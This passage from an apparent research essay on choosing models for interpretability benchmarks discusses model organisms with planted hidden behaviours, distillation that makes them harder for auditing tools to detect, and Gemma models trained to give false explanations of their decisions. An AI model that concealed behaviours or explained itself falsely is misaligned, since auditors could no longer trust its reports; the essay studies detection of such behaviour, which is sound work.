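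Distillation made behaviours harder to detect, and did so more reliably than mixing. Szablewski and colleagues trained 96 further models, called students, on responses written by organisms or by models instructed to show the behaviour. Each student had a different base model from its teacher. The activation oracle identified the behaviour 16.3% of the time in students of trained organisms, compared with 41.1% in organisms trained directly. For students of DPO-trained organisms, the rate was 5.6%. This may be because students are trained only on the teacher's ordinary responses, not on the oddly written data used to train the teacher.

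These organisms are small, and their behaviours are harmless. Two organisms with similar rates on one set of prompts may also differ in other respects. Even so, the results are strong evidence against judging a method by organisms made with a single recipe. The methods also depended heavily on comparing the model with an earlier version, and auditors of a new commercial model may not have a suitable one. Without that comparison, the logit lens scored below 0.0001 at the last layer in every case.

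### When asking the model works just as well

A method can also get credit for information that anyone could get by asking the model. *Pando* was designed to separate this information from what the method itself contributes. Each of its 720 versions of Gemma-2-2B makes yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, using a randomly generated rule that depends on one to four of ten listed attributes. A third learned to explain their decisions correctly, a third learned no explanations, and a third learned to give false explanations that cite attributes the rule doesn't use.

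A language model then had to work out the rule from ten decisions and predict the other 90. It saw either the ten decisions alone or the same decisions with the output of one tool. "Asking the model" means starting its reply with "yes, because" or "no, because" and letting it continue. RelP is a gradient-based method that estimates how much each attribute contributed to a decision. The table shows the percentage of correct predictions, with 90% intervals of about 2 points either way:

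| Information added to the ten decisions | Correct explanations | No explanations | False explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.0 | 75.0 | 75.0 |
| Asking the model | 81.8 | 76.4 | 73.1 |
| RelP | 79.4 | 79.7 | 78.7 |
| Simple gradients | 75.8 | 77.9 | 77.6 |
| Logit lens | 72.8 | 74.6 | 75.5 |
| SAE features | 72.0 | 74.9 | 74.9 |
| Circuit tracing | 70.7 | 73.3 | 75.5 |

When models explain themselves correctly, RelP adds 6.4 points of accuracy, but asking the model for its explanation adds 8.8, so RelP gives an auditor no advantage over asking. A benchmark that included only these models and never asked them would show only RelP's gain. When models give false explanations, asking lowers accuracy while RelP still adds 3.7 points, which is better evidence that RelP provides information an auditor couldn't get from the model's explanation.

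*Pando* also derives a limit on how much any tool can help:

gain in accuracy ≤ √(½ I(Y; W | D, V, X))

Here I measures how much information the tool's output W adds about the decision Y beyond the known decisions D, the model's explanation V and the new case X. If I is 0.02 nats, the best possible predictor gains at most 10 percentage points. If the explanation contains the full rule, I is 0 and no tool can help. A benchmark must therefore control what the model reveals when asked, or a tool's score will be hard to interpret.

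The tools' outputs suggest why most of them failed. *Pando* measured how much of the variation in each tool's attribute scores depended on whether the rule used the attribute. The share was 56% for RelP but only 2% for the logit lens, where 47% of the variation depended on which attribute was being scored. The logit lens would give "color" much the same score whether or not colour affected the decision.

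RelP's advantage is less impressive next to another of *Pando*'s baselines, a program that generates 200,000 possible rules, discards those that contradict the ten decisions and takes a vote among the rest. Without any access to the model's internals, the program scored 76.3%, 77.1% and 78.5% in the three conditions, almost the same as RelP when the explanations were false. The program is given the form of the rule, which is an unfair advantage, but its results suggest that some of RelP's benefit comes from making up for the language model's poor use of the ten decisions.

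### Organisms that lose other abilities

*Pando*'s results may also depend on damage from fine-tuning. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, tested 80 of its car-buying models for abilities unrelated to the planted rule. On average, the models reached 85.7% of the original Gemma's score for chat quality. They scored 46.7% for how natural their reasoning was, where 100% means a judge could not tell their solutions to maths problems from Gemma's. Retraining the models on the same rules with DPO significantly improved both scores.

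They then reran *Pando*'s test. The logit lens improved most on the models that had recovered the most general knowledge and chat quality, and changes in measured model quality accounted for about a quarter of the variation in its improvement. In 19 OLMo organisms from *The Model Organism Lottery*, the logit lens also did better on models with more general knowledge (a rank correlation of 0.76) and better chat quality (0.61). These are only correlations, and the 19 organisms have just three behaviours among them, so the choice of behaviour could affect both model quality and the logit lens's performance. But the results raise the possibility that the logit lens did badly in *Pando* partly because the models were damaged.

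Organisms can therefore make a behaviour unrealistically easy or hard to detect. Narrow fine-tuning leaves traces that help methods that compare the organism with the original model, while damage to other abilities may hinder the logit lens. Fixing one problem can also worsen the other. Minder and colleagues recommend mixing in as much unrelated data as possible, but Wang, Bau and Wallace advise against adding chat data by default, because OLMo organisms trained on a mixture of conversations lost chat quality and natural reasoning.

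They prefer to train with DPO and then average the organism's weights with the original model's:

new weights = (1 − q) × original weights + q × organism's weights

The model is the organism at q = 1 and the original model at q = 0. Lowering q tends to restore the lost abilities but weakens the planted behaviour, so designers need to measure both before choosing q.

### What 720 versions of Gemma say about Llama

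*Pando* fine-tuned all 720 of its models from Gemma-2-2B. They are a large sample for estimating how well RelP works on versions of Gemma-2-2B fine-tuned in this way, but they include only one base model for estimating how well it works across base models. The narrow intervals in *Pando*'s results describe variation between rules and fine-tuning runs, not variance between model families.

Researchers can still use many organisms from one base model to test whether a score depends on the training recipe. A clear failure on one base model is also enough to refute the claim that a method works on every model, but a success is only a reason to try the method on others. For example, if the logit lens detects a behaviour in OLMo organisms, the result might not carry over to Llama, since rankings changed between OLMo and Gemma.

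Model organisms test whether methods transfer between models, not whether findings do. Researchers planted the submarine habit in both OLMo and Gemma, so detecting it in both reveals nothing about what the two models otherwise have in common. Similarly, the IOI circuit in InterpBench is not evidence that transformers tend to develop such a circuit on their own, because that evidence can only come from models trained without the circuit in mind.

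To learn about other base models, researchers need to plant the same behaviours in several of them, using several recipes and matching the behaviours' strength. A lack of tools can limit such comparisons. Ready-made SAEs exist for only some models, so Szablewski and colleagues tested SAEs only on their Gemma organisms, where just 1 of 12 scored above the level expected from noise. Without SAE results for OLMo, they could not tell whether the problem lay with SAEs in general or with the one they had used for Gemma.

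## Choosing the models for a benchmark

Researchers have to choose which models to use, whether they plant behaviours in several base models or study models as released. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) gave reasons for their choice of models in *MIB*, a benchmark for mechanistic interpretability methods, so *MIB* is a useful case to start from.

### The models in MIB

MIB scores methods on finding the circuit for a task and on finding where a model stores an intermediate result, such as the carried digit in an addition. For both, Mueller and colleagues chose GPT-2 Small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B to cover a range of sizes, families, abilities and prominence in interpretability research. They included GPT-2 Small because researchers have studied it so much, but they note that such a small model may use qualitatively different mechanisms from larger ones. Qwen-2.5 performs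 well for its size but had received little study. Following InterpBench, they also trained a fifth model with a known IOI circuit so they could check directly whether a method finds the right connections.

Including a little-studied model made a clear difference. To score circuit-finding methods, Mueller and colleagues keep a growing share of a model's connections, from 0.1% to all of them, and measure faithfulness at each size. The score is the area between the faithfulness curve and a perfect faithfulness of 1, so lower is better. A method whose circuits had a faithfulness of 0.6 at every size would score 0.4. The table shows results for IOI in MIB's two smallest models. All the results come from MIB except those for IPE, which scores whole paths from input to output. IPE was an entry in a competition based on MIB, described in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov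 and colleagues, 2025).

| Method | GPT-2 Small | Qwen-2.5 0.5B |
|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG (on inputs) | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| UGS, which learns what it can remove | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Edge attribution patching | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| Exact patching of every connection | 0.02 | 0.49 |
| IPE | 0.02 | 0.57 |
| Random circuit | 0.75 | 0.72 |

On GPT-2 Small, the five methods score within 0.01 of each other, so testing on that model alone would give no reason to prefer one. On Qwen-2.5, two of them score much closer to a random circuit than to the best method. Mueller and colleagues suggest that exact patching did poorly there because it is slow, which forced them to use fewer examples, and because it tests each connection separately. Neither reason obviously explains why it does so well on GPT-2 Small. EAP-IG and UGS did equally well on both models, so the contrast doesn't show that methods in general fail on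 little-studied models. The two models also differ in age, design and training data, so the contrast may not be due to how much each has been studied.

In a footnote, Mueller and colleagues warn that studying the same tasks can lead to "hill-climbing on narrow distributions", and suggest using new models and tasks to check whether progress is real. They followed this advice for tasks. Besides the familiar IOI and arithmetic tasks, they included two kinds of multiple-choice question that interpretability researchers had barely studied. They also keep a private test set, whose IOI sentences use names and objects that don't appear in the public data. However, the private prompts run on the same four models as the public ones, so the private set will reveal overfitting to the public prompts but not to the models.

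Entrants also used fewer models than the benchmark offered. In the 2025 competition, one team's three methods have results only for GPT-2 Small and Qwen-2.5 0.5B. Arad and colleagues suggest that limits on memory, running time or GPU access could explain gaps like this. Mueller and colleagues ran exact patching and UGS only on the smaller models, because the methods were too slow or needed too much memory on the larger ones. Including an 8-billion-parameter model in a benchmark may therefore add little to a comparison of methods.

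### What other benchmarks run on

MIB's range of models is wide for the field. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 200 SAEs of seven designs, but trained them on one middle layer each of Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B. It also scored Google's published SAEs for Gemma-2 2B and 9B, and based its main conclusions on Gemma-2-2B. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared ways of steering models and detecting concepts, using only the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-2 2B and 9B. Its concepts came from descriptions of the features in Google's SAEs for those models, so existing tools directly influenced the choice of models.

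AxBench is best known for finding that prompting steers a model better than any other method tested, and that SAEs are not competitive. This general claim about methods rests on two sizes of one model family. Mechanistic Validity's *Criterion E6*, part of an online set of standards for claims about mechanisms, would not count a second size as a test of generalization across architectures. It requires another model family, a stated rule for matching components, and the result expected by chance. The criterion is meant for findings, but its distinction between size and family is just as useful for methods.

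*RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) tests whether methods can separate facts about the same entity, for instance by making a model place Paris in Asia while it still answers that Parisians speak French. It uses one model, Llama-2 7B. One test holds out a quarter of the cities and other entities, and another holds out a quarter of the prompt templates, so RAVEL, like MIB, tests generalization to new inputs.

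Work from 2026 has largely kept these models. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) evaluated 252 SAEs from SAEBench, all trained on the original two models. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) tested a new fine-tuning method on 500 AxBench concepts in Gemma-2 2B. *Steering LLMs?* (2026), which defends SAEs against the AxBench result, reports ratings for Gemma-2 9B. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) reports side effects of steering in Gemma-2 2B and 9B. A newer benchmark, *FaithSteer-BENCH* (2026), covers six models from three families, but three of them are versions of Llama 2, which dates from 2023.

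Keeping the same models makes new results comparable with old ones, and for some purposes one model is enough. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) found that two of SAEBench's measures can fall as an SAE trains, as if training made the SAE worse. The experiment used a single layer of Gemma-2-2B, but failing there is enough to show that a measure is unreliable. If a measure had worked well on that layer, researchers would still need to test it on other models.

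Scoring more models doesn't take a prohibitive amount of compute. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) ran SAEBench on two further models, and its estimates for six of the evaluations add up to 54 minutes per SAE on Gemma-2-2B, 72 on Qwen-2.5-3B and 138 on Gemma-2-9B. These figures exclude SAE training, which is probably the greater obstacle for model families without published SAEs.

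Two efforts from 2026 approach the choice of models differently. *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) proposes a competition in which entrants predict whether a model that solved a difficult maths problem would also solve altered versions. At least eight models will come from the top entries to an earlier maths competition, with a separate track for models below 10 billion parameters, where SAEs are practical. The models are far more capable than those in MIB. But the 240 test cases combine 30 problems with eight models, and every type of model in the private test will also appear in the public validation data, so the competition will test whether methods work for new problems but not whether they work for new types of model.

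The other effort is a reproducibility challenge from BlackboxNLP, the workshop that hosted the MIB competition. It invites researchers to recheck published interpretability results, including on different models, and welcomes negative findings. Participants pick their own models, so their results won't provide a comparison on a common set. Barez and colleagues write that the field still lacks widely accepted standards for benchmarks. They suggest directions for tasks, toy models and behaviours, but not for the range of ordinary models.

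### Which models the results should apply to

Models can only be representative of a particular population, so designers should first name their target population, the set of models they want to draw conclusions about. Trott compares this to a problem in cognitive science, where studies long drew conclusions about people in general by studying English speakers from Western, industrialised countries. There are at least three reasonable targets for a benchmark of language models.

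One population a benchmark can target is all transformers, including those that nobody has trained yet. Claims of universality are about this population, and it is the right target for researchers who want to know what results from the architecture and the task of predicting text alone. Findings about it would also remain relevant after any particular product is retired. But nobody can list all these models, and the released ones cover only the designs that developers found worth paying for. Researchers who choose this target would do better to train many small models, varying one factor at a time, than to download popular ones.

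Another target population is the open-weight models in current use. This choice is practical because designers can list the models, anyone can check the results, and researchers who adopt a method for its score will mostly apply it to models like these. But the population changes within months, so any conclusion needs a date.

The third is the small number of deployed systems that affect the most people. If the purpose of interpretability is to find dangerous behaviour, success on these systems matters more than success on a hundred obscure ones. There may also be few enough to test them all, which would avoid having to generalize from a sample. But most of them are closed, so outsiders can't run experiments on their internals, and a developer who can may have reasons not to publish a poor result. One compromise, as in the AIMO proposal, is to test the most capable open-weight models for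 one important use. These may still differ from closed models in ways that nobody outside the companies can check.

For a public benchmark, current open-weight models seem the best choice because they are the only one of the three groups that outsiders can both list and test. Designers who choose this group should avoid the broader phrase "language models" in their conclusions.

### Listing what exists

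Drawing models at random from everything available would not solve the problem. Trott points out that commercial and research interests determine which models exist, so they are not a representative sample of possible models. A random draw from a public repository would not even represent developers' choices well. Yax, Oudeyer and Palminteri (2024) estimated in *PhyloLM* that users of Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, created a few hundred new language models every day, most of them based on existing ones. If two families accounted for 60% of uploads, a random draw of eight models would contain about five from those families.

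It is better to list pretraining runs, with one row for each model that a developer trained from random weights and its fine-tuned versions recorded under it. Each row should give the developer, date, size, architecture, tokenizer and training data, as far as these are public, and any models whose outputs went into the training data. Designers should fix the list on a stated date and record why they excluded any model. Otherwise, they may drop models on which their favourite methods work badly.

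### Spreading the choice across known differences

With a list in hand, designers can stratify, which means dividing the models into groups and choosing from each. Five differences seem most important.

Attention type is one factor in choosing models, because Venkatesh's results don't settle whether grouped-query attention concentrates circuits in fewer heads. Models that replace some or all attention with other mechanisms belong in a separate group, since claims about attention heads may not apply to them.

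Model size also matters. In Trott's Pythia models, heads that attend to the previous token appeared earlier in training in the larger models and became more sharply focused. *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* (2026) steered models towards calling a different tool from the one they would have chosen. This worked on every instruction-tuned model tested with at least 4 billion parameters, but only unevenly on smaller ones. A benchmark with no models above 3 billion parameters could have led to a much more pessimistic conclusion.

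Models are harder to group by training data because most developers publish little about it. A workable minimum is one model with public training data and another whose data has a clearly different mix of languages or subjects.

Researchers can study post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant or a reasoning model, by comparing the base and post-trained versions of the same model. Because the two versions share their pretraining, a difference between them is better evidence about post-training than a difference between Llama and Qwen. In the tool-calling study, steering redirected the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B in 126 of 210 cases (60%) and the base model in 91 (43%). Part of that gap arose because the base model was worse at choosing tools. It chose the right tool before steering in only 182 cases, and steering worked in 83 of those (46%).

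The last difference is how much interpretability researchers have already studied a model. Mueller and colleagues judged this informally, but it can be measured. One possible index is

attention(m) = (1/N) × Σ 1/kₚ

where N is the number of mechanistic papers in a chosen period, the sum runs over those that ran experiments on the internals of model m, and kₚ is the number of models in paper p. Suppose there are ten papers. Four study only GPT-2 Small, three study both GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2-2B, and three study only Qwen3-8B. GPT-2 Small then scores (4 + 3 × ½) / 10, or 0.55, Gemma-2-2B scores 0.15 and Qwen3-8B scores 0.30. Dividing by kₚ prevents a paper that runs one quick test on 20 models from counting as 20 detailed studies.

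Dong and colleagues' count of NLP papers shows that the index can be computed with software and a hand check. The index should come with a second figure, the number of published SAE and transcoder sets for the model, because these tools attract future studies. Combining the two into one number would require arbitrary weights. The index is also worth computing for whole model families, since a method tuned to Pythia-160M may well suit Pythia-410M.

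The index needs a date because it quickly becomes outdated. In 2025, Mueller and colleagues described Qwen-2.5 as little studied, but Rai and colleagues, Venkatesh, and Armstrong and colleagues all used it in work published in 2026. The index also counts only published work, so designers can't use it to tell which models researchers tried and abandoned. Research attention is also confounded with other differences between models. GPT-2 Small, for example, is heavily studied but also old and tiny. To find out whether research attention itself matters, designers need to compare GPT-2 Small with a little-studied model of similar size and age.

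Three attention types, three sizes, two kinds of data, two kinds of post-training and two levels of research attention make 72 combinations, and a panel of eight models can cover at most eight of them. A more realistic goal than covering them all is to choose models so that no two differences always occur together. For example, if every large model in the panel is also a reasoning model, researchers can't separate the effects of size from those of post-training.

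### Models with common ancestors

Two models from different developers may still be closely related. They may have trained on the same web pages, one may have trained on the other's outputs, or their developers may have copied the same published design. If a finding holds in both, the second success is weaker evidence of generalization than it seems. Linguists looking for universals have the same problem. Related languages inherit features from a common ancestor, so linguists often sample only one language from each family.

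For language models, Yax and colleagues offer a way to estimate relatedness from outputs alone. They adapted a measure from population genetics, treating a prompt as a gene and each possible continuation as a variant of that gene. The similarity of models 1 and 2 is

S = Σ P₁(a|g) P₂(a|g) / √(Σ P₁(a|g)² × Σ P₂(a|g)²)

where P(a|g) is the probability that a model continues prompt g with text a, and each sum runs over all prompts and continuations. Suppose there is one prompt with two possible continuations. If model 1 chooses them 80% and 20% of the time and model 2 chooses them 60% and 40% of the time, S is 0.56 / √(0.68 × 0.52), or 0.94. If the models never give the same continuation, S is 0. The distance between them is −log S.

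Yax and colleagues sampled 32 short continuations for each of 128 prompts, and compared only the first four characters so that differences between tokenizers would not matter. For five fine-tuned descendants of Mistral 7B with a known history, the distances between models reproduced the family tree when the prompts came from mathematical texts. With prompts from code, the structure was right but the root was in the wrong place. Across 111 open and 45 closed models, most families formed clear groups. OPT, Pythia and Falcon were more mixed, which Yax and colleagues connect to OPT, Pythia and one of the Falcon models having trained on versions of Common Crawl, a large archive of web pages. A panel with one model from each of these three families would look more varied than it is.

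The distances also reflect what models can do. Yax and colleagues used them to predict scores on six standard tests, leaving out one model family at a time and predicting its scores from the others. The correlation between predicted and actual scores averaged 0.68.

Models with similar outputs can still have different mechanisms, and this is most likely when one model has been distilled from the other. Choe and colleagues tested Qwen and Llama models that had been trained on DeepSeek's outputs, and found that on factual recall most still behaved internally like the models they started from. Designers should therefore record the source of each model's initial weights and of its training text, and treat models as related if they share either. One of the three highest-ranked models in the competition that supplies the AIMO challenge is a Qwen3 model trained on outputs from DeepSeek-R1. If other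 top entries also build on Qwen, eight models chosen for their performance could come from only two or three separate pretraining runs.

Some related models are worth including deliberately, such as a base model and its post-trained version. Designers should count such a pair as one family and treat it as a comparison within that family.

### An entry rule, and whom it removes

Most benchmarks require models to have some competence at the task, because a model that can't do the task has no mechanism to compare. In the tool-calling study, for example, the smallest model, Gemma 3 270M, chose the right tool no more often than chance (1 time in 15), and steering had no real effect on it.

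However, competence rules remove some kinds of model far more often than others. Mueller and colleagues measured these accuracies for MIB. ARC is a set of school science questions, and each question in the multiple-choice task is about the colour of an object named in the prompt.

| Task | GPT-2 Small | Qwen-2.5 0.5B | Gemma-2 2B | Llama-3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 0.92 | 0.99 | 0.83 | 0.71 |
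| Multiple choice | 0.06 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| Addition | 0.00 | 0.37 | 0.65 | 0.96 |
| Subtraction | 0.10 | 0.29 | 0.43 | 0.88 |
| ARC, easy | 0.03 | 0.73 | 0.79 | 0.93 |
| ARC, hard | 0.03 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.79 |

According to Arad and colleagues, a model must reach at least 75% accuracy on a task to qualify for it. GPT-2 Small qualifies only for IOI. If addition and subtraction count as one task, the circuit-finding results cover Llama on all five tasks, Gemma on three, Qwen on two and GPT-2 Small on one. Averaging over all these results therefore gives Llama five times the weight of GPT-2 Small. Llama is the only model with results for arithmetic and the hard ARC questions, so these tasks cannot be used to test generalization between models.

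The table also shows that Mueller and colleagues did not apply the rule strictly to these figures. Llama, at 0.71, is in the results for IOI, while Qwen, at 0.73, is missing from those for the easy ARC questions. This may be because they also measured accuracy by having the models rank the possible answers, whereas the models had to generate the right answer for the figures above. GPT-2 Small scored 0.06 on multiple choice, far below the 0.25 that guessing among four letters would give, so it evidently often answered with something other than one of the letters. An entry test should use the same measure as the experiment that follows. For example, if a circuit study measures the gap between two names' logits, the entry test should check which name has the higher logit.

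A fixed threshold also means different things for different tasks. An accuracy of 75% is halfway between guessing and perfection when there are two options, but two thirds of the way when there are four. Designers can correct for this with

competence = (accuracy − chance) / (1 − chance)

and set one threshold for the result.

A model's tokenizer can also be a reason to exclude it. Mueller and colleagues left Gemma and Qwen out of the arithmetic circuits because both split numbers into single digits, regardless of their accuracy. For IOI, every name had to be a single token in every model, so each additional tokenizer may shorten the list of usable names.

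Many studies go further and keep only the prompts that a model gets right, as Huang and colleagues generally did. This makes sense within one model, but in a comparison across models it can leave a weaker model with only easy prompts and a stronger one with nearly all of them. Using only prompts that every model gets right avoids this problem but can discard many prompts. If eight models each answered 90% correctly and their mistakes were independent, only 43% of the prompts would remain. In practice, models tend to fail on the same difficult prompts, so the shared set would be larger. Reporting results for both the shared prompts and each model's own set would show whether the choice of prompts matters.

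Designers should fix the entry rule before they run any interpretability method, and they should publish the accuracy of every model, including those that fail the rule. They should also check beforehand which models on the panel can do each task. A task that only one or two model families can do is a poor choice for a benchmark of generalization, even if it is interesting.

### A sample panel of eight

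The following panel applies the steps above to a hypothetical target, open-weight language models in use in late 2026 with at most 30 billion parameters, so that academic groups can run them. The named versions are examples, and designers should replace all but the first with the newest suitable release from the same family when they finalize the list.

| Model | Developer | Reason for including it |
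|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, base | Google | Heavily studied reference point |
| OLMo 3 7B, base | Allen Institute for AI | Public training data and checkpoints; standard multi-head attention |
| OLMo 3 7B Think | Allen Institute for AI | Same pretraining, then trained to reason at length |
| Qwen3.5 9B | Alibaba | Widely used family; mixes ordinary attention with a cheaper linear form |
| Ministral 3 8B | Mistral | Widely used family that few interpretability tools support |
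| gpt-oss-20b | OpenAI | Mixture of experts |
| Granite 4.0 H Micro | IBM | Mostly Mamba-type layers, with a few attention layers |
| Apertus 8B | Swiss universities | Public data in many languages; little studied |

The panel covers seven developers and includes one pair of models chosen because they are related. Before adopting it, designers should calculate the attention index for each model, measure the distances between the models as Yax and colleagues did, and replace any model that is a near-copy of another. They can't remove every connection, because developers may have trained on other companies' outputs without disclosing it, and all eight models probably learned partly from the same web pages. Models with planted behaviours or known circuits would form a separate group.

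Some findings will not apply to every model. A claim about which tokens attention heads attend to has no meaning in most layers of Granite, and the benchmark should record those cases as "not applicable" rather than as failures. But a claim about function, such as "some component suppresses the repeated name", can be tested in all eight models.

Gemma 2 is the only model here that reflects the field's past work more than its current work, but it is worth including. It lets a team check its procedure. If the team can't reproduce a published Gemma 2 result on Gemma 2 itself, the likely cause is its code or a flaw in the original study, and it should find out which before interpreting failures on the other seven models. Gemma 2 also lets the team relate new scores to those from SAEBench, AxBench and MIB. And if many methods do better on Gemma 2 than on less familiar models of similar ability,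 that suggests researchers have tuned the methods to it, although with only one such model, the cause could also be that Gemma 2 is unusually easy to interpret.

GPT-2 Small would be the natural reference model for a benchmark limited to IOI, but it is a poor choice for anything broader because it fails every other task in MIB. Gemma-2 2B passes on IOI, multiple choice and the easy science questions. A second heavily studied model would add little to these checks and would take the place of a model on which nobody has yet had the chance to tune a method.

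## How many models to test, which to hold back, and how to score

The eight models in the sample panel come from seven developers. For an average result, this spread matters more than the number of models, because models from the same family tend to share the same unusual traits.

### Families count for more than models

Suppose a benchmark measures one effect in every model, such as the share of correct answers lost after an ablation. If the panel has F families with M models each, all drawn at random, the variance of the average effect is

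variance = σ_F² / F + σ_M² / (F × M)

Here σ_F is the standard deviation between families and σ_M is the standard deviation between models within a family. The formula leaves out measurement error, which researchers can reduce by running more prompts. The square root of the variance is the standard error, roughly the typical distance between the panel's average and the average over all families.

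The table uses illustrative values of 0.20 for σ_F and 0.10 for σ_M. The true values will vary from finding to finding.

| Panel | Variance from families | Variance from models | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 models from 1 family | 0.0400 | 0.00125 | 0.20 |
| 4 families of 2 models | 0.0100 | 0.00125 | 0.11 |
| 8 families of 1 model | 0.0050 | 0.00125 | 0.08 |

All three panels have eight models, so the difference in standard error comes entirely from the number of families. Even a thousand models from one family would leave the standard error at 0.20. If the two standard deviations are swapped, so that models vary more within families than between them, the gap between the first and last rows narrows, with standard errors of 0.12 and 0.08. A second model from the same family is worth including only when it helps answer a separate question, as the two OLMo models do for post-training.

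A team with eight models from one family would not notice the problem in its own data. It would see a spread of about 0.10 between its models and calculate a standard error of 0.10 / √8, or 0.035, which is almost six times too small.

### A hundred papers on one model

Psycholinguists had the same problem with words. In 1973, Clark argued that the words and sentences in an experiment have idiosyncrasies, just as the participants do, so researchers who want to draw conclusions about language in general have to treat both as random samples. According to *Random effects structure for confirmatory hypothesis testing* (Barr, Levy and colleagues, 2013), Clark's paper helped move the field towards demanding evidence that results hold beyond the materials used.

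Ball, Chen and Herley (2024), in *Can We Count on LLMs?*, retell a thought experiment that Clark took from Coleman. Suppose that people spell nouns and verbs equally well. One experimenter picks some nouns and verbs at random, tests many people on them, and finds that they spell the nouns significantly better. Another picks different words and finds the opposite. Both results are correct for the words used and would probably recur with new participants, but neither supports a claim about all nouns and verbs. Similarly, a team studying GPT-2 Small and another studying Pythia-160M could reach opposite conclusions about transformers, and each could replicate its result repeatedly on its own model.

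Barr and colleagues give an example in which a cat food manufacturer serves two recipes every day for 28 days, and the cats eat an average of 107 grams of one and 93 grams of the other. Only seven cats ate the 56 meals, so the meals are weaker evidence than 56 independent ones would be. Meals eaten by the same cat are not independent, because each cat has its own tastes.

A hundred papers on GPT-2 Small still study only one model. F and M are both 1, so the standard error in the example is √(0.04 + 0.01), or 0.22, however many papers there are. Further papers reduce measurement error and can reveal mistakes in earlier ones, but they are not independent replications of a claim about transformers.

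More data of the wrong kind can even make the overconfidence worse. In *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI*, Westfall, Nichols and Yarkoni (2017) simulated brain-imaging studies in which the response varied moderately between stimuli. Taking this variation into account shrank the standardized effect by an average of 17% with 16 participants and 64 stimuli, but by 67% with 64 participants and 16 stimuli, because the extra participants made the estimate more precise only for those 16 stimuli. In most of the real datasets they reanalysed, the usual method, which ignores this variation, had inflated the test statistics by 50% to 200%.

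The standard remedy is a mixed-effects model, a regression that estimates how much each source of variation contributes. *Multilingual GSM-Symbolic* (2026), a study of maths problems in different languages, has separate terms for model family, model, variant (with or without reasoning), language and problem template. An interpretability benchmark could use the same structure, with tasks and prompts replacing languages and templates. Barr and colleagues warn that the regression must let the effect vary between units, such as model families. If it allows families to differ in accuracy but assumes that an ablation lowers every family's accuracy by the same number of points, it can produce far too many false positives.

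Regression can't make up for having too few families. Researchers have to estimate σ_F from the panel, and an estimate from few families is uncertain. A 95% interval therefore extends 2.4 standard errors on either side of the average with eight families and 3.2 with four, instead of the usual 2. In the example, that makes the margin 0.19 for eight families with one model each and 0.34 for four families with two models each.

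Designers should also state which sources of variation an interval covers. Ball and colleagues point out that a margin of error that ignores a source is only a lower bound. GPT-4 correctly counted the items in 61% of 15-item lists, with a conventional margin of about 4 points, but rewording the question raised its accuracy to 89%. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026), which compares representations in vision and language models, states that its intervals cover the choice of its 17 vision models but not the sampling of inputs.

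### When a finding holds in every family tested

Some findings are all or nothing, such as whether a model has any component that suppresses the repeated name. If a share p of all families has such a component, the chance of finding it in all k families of a random sample is p^k. Values of p that make this chance smaller than 5% are hard to reconcile with a perfect record, so at 95% confidence

p ≥ 0.05^(1/k)

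A finding that holds in all 5 families tested supports a share of at least 55%. Holding in all 10 supports at least 74%, and holding in all 20 supports at least 86%. To support a share of at least 95%, the finding would have to hold in all of 59 families. One failure in 10 families lowers the bound from 74% to 61%.

The calculation requires independent families. If ten families trained on the outputs of the same few models, they may provide only about five independent tests, and the bound would be closer to 55% than 74%. Measuring the distances between models can reveal related families, but there is no agreed way to convert those distances into a number of independent families.

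Hand-picking model families is a bigger problem because it can make the bound meaningless. If researchers choose ten families in which they already expect the finding to hold, ten successes are likely whether it holds in 90% of all families or only 20%. Choosing only families with published SAEs could unintentionally have a similar effect.

The sample panel of eight doesn't meet the condition either, since its models were chosen for variety. Designers can keep the variety and still draw at random by dividing the listed families into k equally large groups, for instance by attention type and size, and drawing one family at random from each. The bound still holds with p as the average share across groups, because the chance that every draw succeeds is at most p^k. It applies only to the families on the list.

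### Four ways to hold models back

If entrants can tune a method on the models used to score it, its score will overestimate how well it works on other models, even if the panel is well chosen. MIB's private test set protects against tuning on the test prompts, but not on the test models. Designers have four main ways to hold back models.

| Models held back | What can leak | Who pays | Comparison over time |
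|---|---|---|---|
| Whole public families | Everything, since anyone can download the weights | Almost no extra cost | Easy, but scores lose meaning as entrants get to know the models |
| Models released after submission | Only what their public relatives reveal | Whoever adapts the methods and trains SAEs | Requires rerunning old methods |
| Secret models | A little with every score | Organisers, who train the models and run all entries | Easy while the secret lasts |
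| Rotating panel | What entrants learn before a model retires | Organisers, at each rotation | Possible through the models that stay |

Organisers could hold back whole model families, for example by letting entrants develop methods on Gemma and Qwen, then scoring those methods on OLMo and Mistral. This relies on entrants' honesty, because nobody can check whether they tried a method on OLMo first. It also becomes less effective after the first round, when entrants can read which methods did well on OLMo and why.

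A benchmark can test methods on models released after submission, since nobody can tune a method on a model that doesn't exist yet. Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, propose this safeguard for studies that use language models to label data, where a researcher can keep changing the prompt until the desired result appears. Under their protocol, the researcher registers the full procedure and a rule for which models are eligible, then runs the procedure on the first eligible model released afterwards.

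They tried the protocol on two tasks with no real effect to find. One was to detect AI-written reviews among 100 peer reviews from 2020, which they presumed people had written. The other was to judge on which of two days a person had eaten less, using 100 pairs of days with no systematic difference. They ran 11 configurations on 20 models and checked whether each false finding recurred on the next model released. The false findings disappeared in 17 of 23 cases (74%) for the reviews and 32 of 44 (73%) for the diets. In their preregistered test, 6 of 7 disappeared.

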